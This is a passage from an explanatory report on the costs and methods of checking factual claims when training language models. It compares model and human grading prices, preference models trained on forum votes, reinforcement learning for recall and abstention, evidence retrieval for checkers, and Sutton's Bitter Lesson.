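Suppose a developer trains a model for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers to each question. The model writes 500 × 64 × 8 = 256,000 answers. If each answer contains twenty claims, as the soil chemist's biography does, the checker has to judge 5.12 million claims.

Suppose also that the checker reads 1,000 tokens per claim, enough for the claim, the instructions and a few passages. The total is then 5.12 billion tokens. OpenAI charges $1 per million input tokens for GPT-6.1 Terra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026), so the input costs $5,120.

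Output tokens cost $5 per million. A 20-token verdict on each claim would add $512, but 200 tokens of reasoning per claim would add $5,120 and double the bill.

Searching can cost much more than reading. One web search per claim would add $51,200. Chen and colleagues avoided most search fees by collecting web pages for each question in advance. This run has at most 32,000 different questions, so one search for each would cost at most $320, but pages about a question may not cover every claim in the answers.

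A cheaper model would lower the reading cost. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna at 20 cents per million input tokens. The table compares these prices with what researchers paid people.

| Who checks the 256,000 answers | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading only | $0.20 per million tokens | $1,024 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, reading only | $1 per million tokens | $5,120 |
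| GPT-6.1 Terra, with one search per claim | The same, plus 1 cent per search | $56,320 |
| Raters, at the price Min and colleagues paid | $4 per biography | $1,024,000 |
| Raters, at the price Niwa and colleagues paid | $7.50 per claim | $38.4 million |

At the 2024 price of 19 cents per answer, the checker SAFE would cost about $49,000, close to the third row.

The $1 million figure is somewhat too high for this example, because the biographies that Min and colleagues studied contained 26 to 41 claims on average. Paying people to rate twenty-claim answers would cost roughly $500,000 to $780,000. In practice, a developer would have people judge only a sample and train a preference model on their judgments. The totals exclude the computing needed to write the answers and update the model.

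Grading whole answers costs less than checking each claim. Plesner and colleagues estimated the cost of having a model grade health advice against a rubric without looking anything up. Per 1,000 answers, Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20. Grading 96,000 answers, about as many as in one of their training runs, would cost $43 with Gemma and nearly $12,800 with Opus. Opus used about four times as many tokens but cost almost 300 times as much, so most of the difference came from the price per token. The researchers could not afford to train with Opus, so they used it only for evaluation.

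OpenAI offers a 40% discount on jobs that can wait up to eight hours, but the discount is of little use for live training. Each step's rewards must arrive before the next step can begin, so 500 steps could take more than five months if each waited the full eight hours.

### Training once or searching every time

A developer pays for a checker during training, but pays for search every time the model uses it. The developer also pays for the model to read the results. For some older models, OpenAI charges for a fixed 8,000 tokens of search results per call. At Terra's rate, those tokens would cost 0.8 cents, bringing the cost of one search per answer to 1.8 cents.

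A service that gives a million such answers a day would pay $18,000 a day for search. After about 284,000 answers, it would have spent $5,120, which is what the checker's reading cost for the entire training run.

Search supplies facts the model never learned, while training helps it recall what it knows or leave out what it doesn't. The developer may have to repeat the training for the next model. For a product with many users, it could therefore make sense to pay to train a model to recognize when it needs to search.

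### More labels

People have already produced millions of labels for other purposes. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained preference models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the resulting 15 million pairs.

On a test using answers into which researchers had inserted factual errors, the preference models' loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the training data reduced it by about the same proportion. On questions with known answers, such as mathematics and science problems, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones did. More data brought no clear improvement on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to these tests favouring certain styles, such as longer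 answers.

This is good evidence that more labels help a preference model recognize errors. It doesn't show that a chatbot trained with that preference model makes fewer errors, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own.

The source of the labels mattered too. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum scored 72.5 on one benchmark when the pairs came from StackExchange, 60.9 when they came from Quora and 60.7 when they came from Reddit. Few people vote on text about obscure topics, such as biographies of little-known soil chemists, so free labels are probably scarcest where models make the most errors.

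Training on more questions can reduce accuracy. In the CorVer experiments, Fan and colleagues selected 6,621 questions from a pool of 9,680. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the whole pool lowered its average accuracy from 37.7% to 35.1%.

### More reinforcement learning

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning helps models recall facts without looking them up. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

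| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2%, 46.4% | 22.8%, 36.9% | 21.4%, 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5%, 69.9% | 54.9%, 65.9% | 49.4%, 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5%, 31.4% | 21.1%, 27.5% | 17.0%, 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4%, 4.7% | 3.6%, 4.3% | 4.2%, 3.9% |

Accuracy rose substantially on the first three tests but hardly changed on SimpleQA, whose questions are more obscure. This fits the theory that a model can store a fact without being able to state it reliably. Reinforcement learning seems to make such facts easier to recall, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

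Learning what kind of answer the tests expect probably explains only a little of the gain. Training on example answers should teach the same thing, but it raised accuracy on Natural Questions by only 1.4 points on average, while reinforcement learning raised it by 14.4 points.

More training can also change the balance between wrong answers and abstentions without producing more right answers. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for longer with KnowRL, which rewards refusals, the model refused more often but became no more accurate. Additional training therefore moves a model towards whatever the reward favours, whether recall or caution.

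### Larger models

Larger models may gain more from training, but size isn't the only factor. CorVer raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 models by 4.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 5.3 at 8 billion and 11.3 at 14 billion. Larger models usually know more, and Fan and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge can make better use of an imperfect reward. For Llama models, however, the gain fell from 7.4 points at 3 billion parameters to 4.8 at 8 billion.

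More knowledge doesn't make a model more likely to abstain. GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record on AA-Omniscience, but for most of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A developer who wants fewer wrong answers from a larger model still has to train it to abstain on some questions or give it access to search.

### More documents

Niwa and colleagues measured how well models judged 1,738 claims with different amounts of evidence. Their score, macro-F1, averages F1 over three verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough information.

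| What the model received with the claim | Llama-3.1-Swallow | LLM-jp-4 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage the annotators relied on | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A longer extract from the same page | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In the last two rows, which are the most informative, the model received at most about 6,000 characters, including the passage the annotators had relied on. The two commercial models did almost equally well in both cases, but the smaller Japanese models did worse when they had to choose among pages. Llama-3.1-Swallow did barely better with ten pages than with none.

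More documents therefore help only if the model can find the relevant one. Real searches are harder than this test because they may not return the right page.

Extra context can also bias a checker. When LLM-jp-4 received the original question and the chatbot's whole answer along with the passage, the share of claims it labelled "supported" rose from 54% to 93%, even though its instructions were to judge only the one claim. The two commercial models changed much less. A developer who uses a small model as a checker may get better results by giving it less context.

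### Manual work inside automatic methods

An automatic checker needs a list of trusted sources. Niwa and colleagues used 1,397 web domains, including government sites, 73 media organizations and 1,029 listed companies. They added two groups of sites after annotators in a trial needed sources missing from the first version. They also removed two fact-checking sites that might give away the answers. The list is specific to Japan, so researchers elsewhere would have to compile their own.

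Someone also has to write the checker's instructions and decide which verdicts it can give. *MUCH* uses only two labels because a neutral label, considered for claims that were neither clearly true nor clearly false, caused most of the disagreements between annotators.

Reference answers also need updating. The right answer to 46% of the questions that Niwa and colleagues used can change over time, for example when a company changes its policy. They dated each label but acknowledge that continued use will require new evidence and labels.

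The low cost of grading with Gemma also excludes the cost of having physicians, lawyers and financial experts write the rubrics. Plesner and colleagues had no reliable way to pick a good, cheap checker in advance. They screened 52 models, selected 12 for further experiments and used over 11,000 GPU-hours in total. Gemma 4 26B captured 95% of the available improvement on average, but they chose it after seeing the training results. Another cheap checker captured only 46% on one set of health questions.

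Audits are hard to automate because somebody has to check the automatic checker's verdicts. Plesner and colleagues cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge can at most halve the number of correct labels needed to evaluate a model at least as strong as the judge. If an evaluation would otherwise take 1,000 hand-checked answers, people would still have to check at least 500. This limit applies to measuring a model's performance, not to training it, so a developer can still train on millions of automatic verdicts.

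Some of this work gets cheaper when repeated. Huang and colleagues found that most of their cost came from the first expert check. Later rounds took less time because fewer disagreements remained and the specialists already knew the reports.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

If people supply the rules, labels and references, it matters whether their effort is better spent on facts or on general methods. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues for general methods on the basis of AI's history:

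1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This helps in the short term and is satisfying for the researchers.
3. In the long run, progress slows down, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from a method that uses much more computing, through search or learning.

He uses "search" to mean trying out many possibilities, such as moves in a game, not looking things up on the web. His examples include chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997 while most researchers were trying to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks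 replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

He thinks this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. Recent prices mostly support this. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% three weeks after its launch, as Axios reported, and priced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the rate of GPT-5.6 Terra. Prices for the most capable models can also rise. GPT-5.5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.4, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). Pharmacists' hourly rates are unlikely to fall as quickly as the price of GPT-5.6 Luna did.

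Language models learned from text much of what Cyc's staff had written by hand, which fits the argument well. CorVer, which replaced a language-model checker with simple text counts, is a smaller example.

People have to build checkers and benchmarks by hand. A Go program can play millions of games against itself because the rules determine who won each one. Where a chemist studied can't be worked out from rules, so people have to record it and decide which records a checker should trust. Even CorVer depends on reference answers and on thresholds that its developers chose.

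This objection is correct, but it doesn't refute Sutton, who wants developers to build in methods of discovery rather than the discoveries themselves. A checker that looks facts up is closer to such a method than a database of chemists is. People also had to transcribe recordings to test speech recognition systems, but the statistical methods still won.

His argument is therefore strong against entering facts one by one, but much weaker against writing the standards a checker uses to judge them. It also concerns the long run, so an airline that needs correct answers about refunds this year may still do best with written rules.

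### Combining methods and letting models write the checks

Combining methods often works better than using one alone, as with CorVer's combination of text counts and exact answer scores. Wang and colleagues trained preference models first on forum votes and then on smaller sets of human comparisons. This improved performance by more than 5% on many tests. The benefit was greatest when there were few human comparisons, which suggests that cheap labels can help make up for a shortage of expensive ones.

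Combining a cheap model with an expensive one isn't always the best way to cut costs. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that checks comments in reviews of scientific papers by splitting each comment into the premises it depends on and checking those. The system matched GPT-5.5 judging whole comments, at about half the cost. Without reasoning in the splitting step, the cost on one set of reviews fell to a quarter with little loss of accuracy. On the other two sets, the system scored 1.7 to 3.2 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. A cascade, in which a cheap model handles the easier cases and passes the rest to an expensive one, cost about three quarters as much as GPT-5.5 alone and was less accurate than the premise-based system.

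In that system, a model writes the list of things to check, so a person doesn't have to write one for every comment. For the Japanese benchmark, a small Llama model split the answers into claims and wrote the search queries, but people judged the evidence. *When Models Lie, We Learn* used GPT-4o to mark the false passages, at an estimated cost of $535, and people then checked 100 of the English examples.

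Models are therefore taking over the repetitive parts, such as splitting answers and writing queries. There is less evidence that they can also decide what counts as correct. A model that writes both a rule and its test can make the same mistake in both, and *interwhen*'s proofs have the same weakness. People can catch such mistakes by writing some test cases themselves, without looking at the model's rule.
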